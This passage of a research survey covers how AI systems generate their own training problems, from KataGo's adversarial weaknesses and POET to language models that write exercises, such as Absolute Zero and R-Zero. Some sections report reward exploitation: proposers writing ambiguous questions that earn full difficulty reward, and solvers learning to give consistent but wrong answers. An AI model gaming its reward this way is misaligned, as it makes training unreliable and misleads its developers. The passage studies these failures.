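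The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker used about 14% as much training compute as KataGo, and it loses to human amateurs. This is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top picture, in which strong players should reliably beat weak ones.

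A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any computer help. KataGo therefore has a general weakness in its play, which a person can exploit without access to the network.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against an updated version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network with a much deeper search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One trained KataGo against a new attacker in each of nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision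 transformer, in case the network design caused the weakness. Newly trained attackers won a large share of games against all three defences.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo after training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
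| The same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Extra search helped KataGo, but even 10 million positions per move did not fully protect it. The December 2023 version, searching 512 positions per move, also lost 91% of games to an unrelated attack in which it gave away two stones for no reason.

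With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions shares the learner's mistakes, so neither side has a reason to steer the game towards positions that expose them. Millions of self-made problems can therefore leave out a whole region of the game. The defence's success against the original attacker supports this explanation, since supplying the missing positions fixed the weakness they covered.

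But the defence failed against slight variations of the same attack, which human players find no harder to handle. This points to a weakness in the learner, because a better one would have generalised from the examples it had. Both inputs were limiting KataGo, and the nine-round defence gives a rough idea of how much compute each needs, since finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to find varied attacks with less compute, and for training methods that use more varied opponents.

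### What the rules of a game fix in advance

AlphaZero used the rules of each game to compute the exact result of every move, to recognize when a game had ended, and to determine who had won. Because it could compute the result of a move, it could search ahead without acting in the real world. By contrast, a programmer can't compute in advance how users will respond to a new product, and a scientist may wait months for a result that colleagues then dispute.

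Go's symmetry also keeps its problems solvable. Both sides play by the same rules and one of them must win, so an opponent can make the game harder only by playing better. A system that writes exercises has no such constraint. Amplify Partners, an investment firm, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that self-play is "so much harder to use in real world domains" than in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Brown gives the example of a teacher that is rewarded whenever its student fails, and so sets impossible problems.

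Finally, a game defines what counts as getting better. The only aim in chess is to win, whereas a language model that gets better at beating its copy in a debate may only have become more persuasive. AlphaZero's progress also stayed within the game it was playing. Silver and colleagues trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go, and no amount of play at Go would have led the program to chess. People had invented all three games and chosen them as worth mastering.

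## Algorithms that invent training environments

An algorithm that invented games, or whole worlds with tasks in them, would make a self-improving system much less dependent on people for its problems. Researchers have tried to write such algorithms since the 1970s. Several of their programs eventually stopped producing new problems, though not always for the same reason.

### Programs that chose their own questions

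AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis, explored elementary mathematics without a set goal. It started with 115 concepts, such as set equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding something promising to look at (Lenat 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). AM kept a list of possible tasks, rated each one by the reasons for doing it, and worked on the highest-rated one.

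In one run, after AM had defined the divisors of a number, a heuristic about extreme cases led it to look for numbers with very few divisors. Only the number 1 had a single divisor. AM found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors, which are primes. It then found that all its numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, and that their square roots seemed to be primes. AM raised the ratings of all these concepts, which made further tasks about them more likely. Within a couple of hours it had defined about 300 new concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. It also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorization, although it could only test examples, not prove anything.

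AM then largely stopped making discoveries. As its new concepts moved further from the ones it had started with, its fixed heuristics worked less well on them. Lenat concluded that the program needed to discover new heuristics too, and built a successor, Eurisko, to do so. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the results were terrible at first.

Lenat eventually traced the trouble to the way the programs stored ideas. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp and invented new concepts by making small changes to these programs. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change to a two-line definition often produced another meaningful concept. As the definitions grew to half a page, fewer changes produced anything useful. The heuristics were even longer, at about 60 lines. When Lenat split them into pieces of about 3 lines, small changes began to produce good heuristics again. In *Why AM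 and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown concluded more generally that representation has a crucial role in forming theories.

If this is right, AM never ran out of possible questions, but the share worth asking fell until the search was hardly worth continuing. More computing time would mostly have produced more useless concepts. But a program that could make sensible changes to half a page of code might have kept going, so the diagnosis also points to AM's limited ability. The diagnosis rests largely on Lenat's own experience with two programs. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) notes that even this much follow-up was unusual in AI. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because researchers had not done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

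Eurisko did have one famous success, winning a 1981 tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program designed fleets, fought simulated battles between them and turned the results into design rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, whereas Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. But Lenat still supplied much of the judgement about what was worth pursuing. He checked the program's work after every 12 hours or so of running time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and attributed the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

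### Artificial life that stopped evolving

Evolution on Earth has kept producing new forms for about four billion years, and researchers in artificial life have tried to reproduce this in software. In Tom Ray's system Tierra, the organisms are small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. Standish says in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra and a similar system, Avida, produced a rich diversity of organisms at first but eventually petered out. He measured complexity in one Tierra run of six billion instructions, roughly by how much of an organism's code affected its behaviour. Organisms grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526 but did not become more complex.

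The usual explanation is that the organisms quickly run out of problems to solve in a simple environment. An experiment with Avida supports this, because complexity did increase when researchers set the organisms a series of arithmetic tasks and rewarded success with extra processor time. The system needed more problems, which people had to write.

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) compares the fossil record with Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, by measuring how many evolutionary innovations appeared and how long they lasted. By this measure, evolutionary activity kept growing in the fossil record but stayed within limits in Echo. The comparison is rough because it counts individual genotypes in Echo but families of species in the fossils.

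### POET: obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced an algorithm that invents environments while training agents to solve them. Each environment is a two-dimensional obstacle course, and each agent is a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker. A few numbers specify the heights of a course's stumps, the widths of its gaps, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground. A walker scores points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. To solve a course, it must reach the end with a score of at least 230.

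1. POET starts with a single pair, a flat course and an untrained walker.
2. It trains every walker on its own course. At each training step it tries 512 slightly different versions of the network and shifts the weights towards the versions that scored best.
3. Once a walker scores at least 200, POET can make new courses from that walker's course by mutation, which means random changes such as higher stumps or wider gaps.
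4. POET keeps a new course only if the walker it inherits from the old course scores between 50 and 300 on it. This test is called the minimal criterion, and it screens out courses that are too hard or too easy. POET gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
5. From time to time, POET tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the walker already there, a copy of the visitor replaces it. This is called transfer.
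6. When the number of active pairs passes a limit (20 in the main experiment), POET retires the oldest.

The minimal criterion serves the same purpose as a window of solve rates, but uses scores. Transfer matters because nobody can predict which course will teach a skill that another course needs. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred this upright walker back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

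Wang and colleagues tested whether POET's courses were necessary by training new walkers directly on five of the hard courses, using the same learning algorithm. The best of five attempts at each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

In a second comparison, the researchers trained the walkers with a conventional curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually enlarged each obstacle to its final size. This often worked on the easiest group of test courses, but not on the two harder groups. Courses in the hardest group had gaps at least twice as wide and ground at least 4.5 times as rough as in a standard benchmark. POET also failed to solve any course in this group when the researchers turned transfer off.

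Here the solver and the learning algorithm stayed the same, and the choice of problems made the difference. The test favours POET, though, because Wang and colleagues picked the target courses from those POET had already solved. They note that POET can't guarantee to reach a target chosen in advance. The conventional curriculum also got only as many training steps as POET had used on the sequence of courses that led to the target. POET had used additional compute on other branches, without knowing in advance which would be useful.

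### Enhanced POET: a larger space of courses

The original POET could only vary the sizes of a few kinds of obstacle, so it was bound to run out of new courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacle sizes with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Early networks are simple and produce flat or sloping ground, but mutations can add parts to them, so the landscapes become more intricate. In principle, a large enough network can produce any landscape.

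The original POET judged how new a course was by comparing its obstacle sizes with those of earlier courses. The new landscapes had no list of obstacle sizes, so novelty had to be measured differently. The replacement measure runs every current and past walker on a course, ranks them by score, and rescales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Two courses are far apart if the walkers rank in a very different order on each.

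Suppose three walkers have rescaled ranks of (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground. The third walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy. On a course with high stumps, the raised leg helps, and the ranks reverse to (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. A slightly bumpier version of the flat course would leave the order unchanged, so its distance from the flat course would be 0. A course's novelty is its average distance from the five courses nearest to it.

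The measure uses no information about stumps or gaps, so it could work in almost any setting where agents receive scores. On the original courses, however, POET needed about 82% more computation with this measure than with the hand-made one to reach the same variety and difficulty.

Wang and colleagues tracked progress by counting the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every walker produced so far, and if some walker eventually solves it. The follow-up *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) describes ANNECS as a measure of how much interesting new content an algorithm generates. But it doesn't measure whether a course teaches anything useful outside obstacle courses.

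The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds of the algorithm. Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line through all 60,000 rounds, although a little more slowly after 30,000. A run of that length took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The two versions also differed in their novelty measure and transfer rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new landscapes. Still, the original could generate only a limited range of courses, which is a good reason to expect it to level off first.

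Wang and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to compute, because harder courses took more training before they could produce new ones. Within a single experiment, a larger space of problems removed the limit on problem supply and exposed a limit on compute. They also expect the supply of courses to run out eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only a limited range of terrain.

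### Choosing environments by regret

POET's minimal criterion depends on thresholds that somebody has to choose, such as scores of 50 and 300. Another family of methods looks for environments in which the agent does much worse than it could have done. The gap is called regret:

regret = best achievable score in the environment − the agent's score.

Nobody knows the best achievable score in a newly invented environment. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates it by training a second solver, called the antagonist, alongside the main one, the protagonist. The proposer earns the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. Suppose it can build three mazes, and scores run from 0 to 1:

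| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Estimated regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight corridor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Winding route | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A proposer rewarded whenever the protagonist failed would seal off the goal, like the teacher in Noam Brown's example. Under PAIRED, the proposer gets the most reward for the winding maze, which the antagonist has solved but the protagonist has not. As the protagonist learns the route, the regret shrinks, so the proposer has to find a different maze.

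The estimate fails when a maze is solvable but neither solver can solve it yet. Both score zero, so the estimate doesn't distinguish this maze from the one with the sealed goal. The range of problems the proposer can use therefore depends on the solvers' ability, and a stronger antagonist would widen it.

ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes small random edits to environments where the agent's estimated regret is high, and keeps the edited versions that also have high regret. Instead of using an antagonist, it estimates regret from how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions. Unlike POET, which produces many specialists, ACCEL trains one agent on all the environments. ACCEL and PAIRED can find only environments that their maze or course format can describe, which is the same limit that stopped the original POET.

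### Larger task spaces and a judge of what is interesting

DeepMind trained its agent AdA on a much larger scale, in XLand2, a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks that differ in the layout of the world and the rules of the game. A curriculum prioritized the tasks from which the agent could learn most. Over time AdA learned to handle a growing range of unfamiliar tasks, at the first attempt or after a few tries.

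Even so, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that the new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They think ten times more compute would almost certainly not have kept the process going. Making the agent larger and adding more tasks each helped AdA generalize more widely, so both the solver and the supply of problems were limiting it. The figure of 25 billion also overstates the variety of the supply, because two tasks can count as different and still teach much the same thing.

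In a very large space of tasks, an agent can always find something new to learn, but most of it is pointless, such as stacking three blocks, then four, then five. Measures of difficulty or learning progress don't rule out such tasks, and nobody has a good formula for what makes a task interesting. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to pick the interesting tasks from those the agent is able to learn, on the grounds that such models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from their training text. Agents trained this way did better than agents that practised random tasks or tasks chosen by learning progress alone.

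The successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses a language model to invent the environments. The model reads descriptions of earlier tasks, proposes a new one in words, and writes the program that creates the simulated world and defines success. A language model then rejects tasks that are too similar to earlier ones to be interesting. An agent trains on the remaining tasks, and the results guide the next proposals.

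A programming language can describe almost any environment, so the format no longer sets an obvious limit on what an algorithm can invent. AM stalled when its definitions grew too long for random changes to produce anything useful, but a language model can make sensible changes to much longer programs. A better model can therefore increase the supply of problems, which is some evidence that optimization power is the limit. The method still depends on how well the model picks environments worth training on, and the agent still needs a lot of compute to train on each new one.

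### Novelty plus learnability

Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended process as one whose products are novel and learnable to a particular observer. The products might be obstacle courses, or versions of an agent saved during training. The observer sees them one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting product *T* after seeing the first *t* products.

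- Novelty: for any *t* and any later *T*, there is an even later *T′* with ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). Seeing more of the history makes any given later product easier to predict.

For example, after seeing 10 courses, an observer might predict course 20 with an error of 0.3 and course 40 with an error of 0.6. This rise in error is a sign of novelty. If the error for course 40 drops to 0.2 once the observer has seen 30 courses, that is a sign of learnability.

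Novelty and learnability are both necessary. An observer can learn the statistics of a television's random static, but after that the static has nothing new to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of static, each change is novel, but the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

Taken literally, novelty has to continue forever, which no experiment can establish. Hughes and colleagues therefore also call a system open-ended up to a certain time horizon. They apply the definition to AlphaGo, AdA and POET, and it is easy to extend to the other systems:

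| System | How long novelty lasted | What limited it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AM | Until its definitions grew long | The way it stored ideas, and its fixed heuristics |
| Tierra | The early part of a run | A simple environment |
| AlphaGo | Throughout its training | The game of Go itself |
| POET | About 20,000 rounds | The format of the courses |
| Enhanced POET | All 60,000 rounds, with a slight slowdown | Compute, and eventually the format |
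| AdA | About a month | The range of tasks and the size of the agent |

AlphaGo meets the criteria of novelty and learnability because its play surprised experts, who could learn from it and were then surprised again by later versions. POET's courses are learnable because each differs only a little from its parent, and they remain novel as long as mutation can produce courses that haven't appeared before. OMNI-EPIC has the widest scope of these systems, but only a very long run could show whether its language model would start to repeat itself.

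Whether a system meets the definition depends heavily on the choice of observer. A person reading Wikipedia articles in a sensible order will find them novel and learnable until they begin to forget the earlier ones, and an observer with a better memory could go on for longer. The definition also doesn't settle what is interesting, a judgment *OMNI* leaves to a language model, because that depends on which errors the observer cares about. And it concerns what an observer learns, which may differ from what helps a solver improve. If an AI system's products become too complex for people to follow, the system stops being open-ended for them, which matters for human control.

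### Worlds generated by learned simulators

Hughes and colleagues also suggested that learned simulators could supply far larger and more realistic task spaces. A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action, so nobody has to program the world. DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it for a few minutes. In November 2025 DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent that could practise in such worlds while a version of the company's Gemini model set tasks and scored the attempts. In February 2026 the driverless-car company Waymo described a simulator based on Genie 3 that generates rare situations on the road.

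These systems can easily produce new environments, but each environment still needs a task and a test of success. In *OMNI-EPIC*, a program can provide the test. In a generated video world, another model usually has to judge the result, and it can be wrong. The simulation can also be inaccurate, so an agent may learn tricks that work only there.

Lenat also pointed out in the Eurisko paper that a program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could not discover Einstein's, because the simulator contains only what went into it. The same limit applies to worlds generated by a network trained on video, to the extent that they follow patterns in that video. An agent can still learn many new skills in these simulations, but to discover something new about the real world, it would at some point have to experiment outside them.

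## Language models rewarded for writing difficult exercises

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on exercises that the models write themselves, and rewarded them for writing ones that are hard but not impossible. The method comes from earlier experiments with small simulated agents. A language model can write a new exercise in seconds, and exercises in programming or mathematics do not need a simulated world.

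### Alice and Bob

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two versions of the same agent, called Alice and Bob. One setting was a small maze with a light switch and a door. Alice sets a task by doing it, for instance by turning on the light, opening the door and stopping. The maze then resets, and Bob has to bring it to the same state. The task must be possible because Alice has just done it.

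If Alice takes *t*_A steps and Bob takes *t*_B, their rewards are

Bob's reward = −γ*t*_B

Alice's reward = γ max(0, *t*_B − *t*_A)

where γ is a constant that sets the scale. The two share a maximum number of steps, *t*_max, and if Bob fails, *t*_B counts as *t*_max − *t*_A. With γ = 1 and a limit of 80 steps, some possible results are:

| Alice's task | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward |
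| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob has mastered it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bob can do it slowly | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Short, and Bob fails | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Long, and Bob fails | 35 | 45 | 10 |

Alice does best with the simplest task that Bob can't complete, which should be only just beyond Bob's ability. Once Bob learns it, Alice has to find another. In the maze, Alice's early tasks involved no objects, and later ones involved one, two and then three. After this practice Bob learned to reach a flag in the maze much faster than an agent that had trained only on reaching the flag. Practice with an Alice that acted at random helped much less.

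Sukhbaatar and colleagues also noticed a weakness that later recurred with language models. Alice earns the most from the single task that is hardest for Bob, so she is not rewarded for covering a wide range of tasks. When the agent was a simulated swimming worm, Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction.

### Absolute Zero: exercises a computer can mark

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both write programming exercises and solve them. Each exercise starts from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the input 3 gives the output 7. Hiding a different part gives three kinds of exercise:

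1. Deduction: given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
2. Abduction: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
3. Induction: given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program.

The checker is software that runs each proposed Python program to get the true output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. It also marks the solver's answers. In abduction, any input that produces the right output counts as correct, and in induction the solver's program must also work on examples the solver hasn't seen.

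The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate, *r*:

proposer's reward = 1 − *r* if 0 < *r* < 1, and 0 if *r* is 0 or 1.

The reward is therefore 0.875 for an exercise that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one it gets right half the time. This favours harder exercises than the reward variance *p*(1 − *p*) would, because the variance is largest when *p* is one half. Invalid or incorrectly formatted proposals receive a penalty.

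Zhao and colleagues started with two 7-billion-parameter Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version specialized in code. The only exercise they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the method would work without it. "Zero" refers only to exercises for this stage of training; the models had already learned from a large body of human text and code.

The average of the coding and mathematics scores rose from 39.8 to 46.8 for the general model, and from 40.2 to 50.4 for the code model. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6. The code model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on programs. Most of the models trained on mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics.

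Part of these gains may come from drawing out abilities the models already had, as happened when a Qwen model improved greatly after training on a single problem. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points. More capable models also gained more within the Qwen family, where code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. When they stopped training the proposer and only prompted it for exercises, the general model's final score fell by only 1.4 points. It fell by 3.0 when they stopped giving the proposer earlier exercises with a request for something different, and by 3.5 when they allowed only deduction exercises. So rewarding difficulty helped a little, but less than varying the exercises did.

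### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without one by letting the solver vote. They made two copies of a model, a proposer and a solver, and trained them in turn:

1. The proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct, and *p̂* is the share of answers that agree with it.
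2. The proposer earns max(0, 1 − 2|*p̂* − ½| − repetition penalty). The penalty is the share of the current batch that has similar wording to the question.
3. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.
4. The solver trains on these questions and earns 1 whenever it gives the majority answer. The next round then begins.

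If five answers out of ten are 12, three are 15 and two are something else, *p̂* is 0.5 and the proposer gets the full reward, minus any repetition penalty. If the right answer is 15, the solver then learns to answer 12 instead.

Huang and colleagues followed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for four rounds. They had stronger models answer samples of the questions, to estimate how often the majority was right:

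| Round | Average mathematics score | Majority correct, according to GPT-4o | Majority correct, according to Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | | 42% |

R-Zero's best score was about the same as the 49.0 the same model reached when trained on human-labelled problems. Huang said in VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling Tencent's R-Zero shows how LLMs can train themselves* that the approach "entirely bypasses" the bottleneck of finding, labelling and curating good datasets. But most of the improvement came in the first round, and the score was falling by the fourth.

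Unreliable marking is an obvious possible cause of the decline. The solver saved after round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, so the questions did get harder, and the majority answer used for marking is more often wrong on harder questions. However, Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers could not fully explain the decline. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when 71% of its majority answers were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until that figure had fallen to 49%. Huang and colleagues suspected that training only on self-made material also reduces diversity or amplifies a model's biases.

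Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8, a larger drop than removing the difficulty filter caused. Variety seems to have mattered more than finely tuned difficulty, as in Absolute Zero.

### Rewarding novelty and adding tools

*OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model partly for the variety of the problems it writes. The model alternates between a teacher that writes problems and a student that solves them, and its collection of problems starts with "What is 1+1?". The teacher's score is the sum of scores for a suitable solve rate, the length of the student's solutions, correct formatting, and diversity. To measure diversity, an existing language model turns each problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A new problem's diversity score is its distance from the closest problem already in the collection, so a near-copy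 gets a very low diversity score.

Over 200 training steps, the topics spread from arithmetic, algebra and geometry to calculus, statistics and trigonometry. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.8 to 38.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning on either of two sets of more than 7,000 human-written problems raised it to at most 37.8.

The teacher had trouble making problems harder without also making them faulty. Kwan and colleagues varied the lowest solve rate that a problem could have and still earn a difficulty reward, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 answer 300 problems from each version:

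| Lowest solve rate rewarded | GPT-5 agreed with the majority answer | GPT-5's solve rate | Student's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 71% | 90% | 38.4 |
| 0.3 | 52% | 81% | 36.8 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 78% | 36.0 |

Lowering the limit made the problems only moderately harder for GPT-5, but far more of them had answers that might be wrong. A solver gives inconsistent answers to broken questions as well as hard ones, and the solve rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The useful range of difficulty was therefore narrower than the range of problems the teacher could write.

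*Agent0* (2025) extends this kind of training to agents that use tools. Two agents start from the same base model and compete over many steps, again without outside data. *Agent0* presents this as a way to go beyond earlier systems, which were limited to the model's built-in abilities and to exercises that end after a single exchange. A solver with tools can attempt problems it could not manage without them, so the proposer should be able to set harder ones. Other researchers have applied similar methods to games and, in *LongZero* (2026), to reasoning over long texts.

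### Variety that is only apparent

A proposer can satisfy a rule against repetition and still keep setting much the same exercise. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports this in R-Zero-style training. The repetition penalty fell from round to round, which suggested growing variety, but two broader measures of repetition rose.

One reason was that the penalty compared only questions in the same batch, so the proposer could repeat questions from earlier rounds without being penalized. The penalty also compared the wording of questions instead of the reasoning they need. For example, one question might ask how many rabbits there are among 20 rabbits and chickens with 56 legs in total, and another how many cars there are among 20 cars and motorcycles with 56 wheels in total. The wording differs, but both reduce to *x* + *y* = 20 and 4*x* + 2*y* = 56.

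Li and colleagues penalized the proposer for writing questions that resembled any from earlier rounds. They compared questions by the skill they exercise, using a second model to translate each one into a short program with generic variable names and then measuring how similar the programs were. They also mixed some old questions into each round so that the solver would not forget what it had learned.

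Starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model as R-Zero, the solver scored 50.7 in mathematics after three rounds and 52.6 after five, whereas R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in round three. This is good evidence that a lack of variety had been limiting the solver, although the old questions may account for some of the difference. The last two rounds did not improve general reasoning, where the average over three benchmarks was 31.5 after round three and 31.4 after round five.

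*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) tests a cruder way to keep a proposer from repeating itself. The method removes 15% or 25% of the words and word fragments available to the proposer, while sparing a protected set, so the proposer can't always reuse its usual phrasing. It does this both while the proposer trains and while it writes the solver's exercises. Removing too many makes the questions incoherent, and new phrasing doesn't guarantee new reasoning, as the example of the rabbits and cars shows.

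In *CS224R Final Report*, a Stanford student project, a proposer given a weak reward for diversity ended up setting puzzles at a single hard level. The solver averaged 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for an ordinary reinforcement learning method. A stronger diversity reward raised the solver's average to about 51%, but generating puzzles uniformly, without a trained proposer, did just as well.

### Filtering out faulty exercises

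Many proposed fixes for these collapses change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether the choice of exercises that enter the training set matters more. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and predict their output. A filter admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output twice. Some versions of the solver earned rewards for matching the true output, and others only for agreeing with their own other answers.

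Under every reward tested, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter on and fell below 1% with it off. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right, and they received more reward on faulty exercises than on sound ones because agreement was easiest there. Solvers marked against the true output failed because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn.

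Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of the programs that should have failed, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. In a toy programming language where every program gives a definite number, however, a solver marked against the true answer did not collapse without the filter, though it did not improve either.

In these results, a solver rewarded only for agreement did almost as well as one graded against the true answers, as long as the exercises were sound. R-Zero's decline may therefore be due less to majority voting than to the questions it is applied to. R-Zero's filter selects questions with moderate agreement among the answers, which ambiguous questions can easily produce, and a mathematics question written in words can't be run to check that it has a definite answer. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) gives a related explanation for plateaus in long runs,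 that the proposer learns to exploit its reward. R-Zero's formula makes this possible because a badly worded question that splits the answers evenly earns the full reward for difficulty.

### When few new exercises are useful

A strict filter prevented collapse but did not keep the model improving. In the run where both roles used true outputs, Pu and colleagues saw rapid learning for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new exercises. Learning then slowed as the solver reused old exercises, and stopped at about step 440. In another filtered run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's late exercises entered the training set, which Pu and colleagues attribute mainly to how few still suited the solver's level. When they loosened the filter to let in 5% of the faulty programs from step 150 onwards, accuracy at step 450 was 42%, compared with 67% under the strict filter.

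The proposer could have kept writing programs indefinitely, but their variety and usefulness are limited. If only seven in a thousand are worth training on, writing ten times as many takes ten times the compute and may still repeat the same few skills.

This is a shortage of good problems, but a more capable model might ease it. R-Zero's smallest model peaked after one round and its 4-billion-parameter model after three. Absolute Zero improved larger models more. A larger model can solve harder exercises and probably write more varied ones. The results above all come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so we can't infer from them how soon a leading model would run out of useful exercises to write.

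Outside material can also add variety. Making curated puzzles half of each batch brought the Stanford project's solver back to 58.3%, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer a few human examples. A proposer can also write exercises that might help the solver with a particular problem it can't yet do.

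## Language models steered to write useful exercises

A solve rate measures how hard an exercise is, but not whether practising it is useful. Several research groups have therefore given the proposer a target, usually a set of problems that the solver can't yet do. Some of their experiments vary only the exercises, keeping the solver and learning algorithm fixed. These come closest to directly testing whether a shortage of good problems limits self-improvement.

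### Exercises built around a theorem

Much of this work uses formal mathematics, where a model writes theorems and proofs in a language such as Lean and a program checks every step. A model proposing a problem only has to write the statement, because Lean can check any proof without an answer key.

Dong and Ma (2025) argue in *STP* that a fixed set of theorems limits RL in two ways. First, practice on high-school problems is unlikely to teach university-level proof techniques. Second, the number of attempts needed to find a first proof grows exponentially, so most of the compute goes into failures. At one point in their experiments, a solver that had proved about 11% of a large collection of theorems generated 2.5 million attempted proofs of the rest, and 131 were correct.

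Their system, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), uses one model as both proposer and solver:

1. The proposer receives a theorem that the model has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses. It writes a related new statement.
2. The solver attempts the new statements and the unproved theorems in the collection, with compute split equally between them.
3. Lean checks the proofs, and the solver trains on the correct ones.
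4. The proposer trains on new statements that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, provided that the proof used the lemma. Further filters remove inelegant statements.

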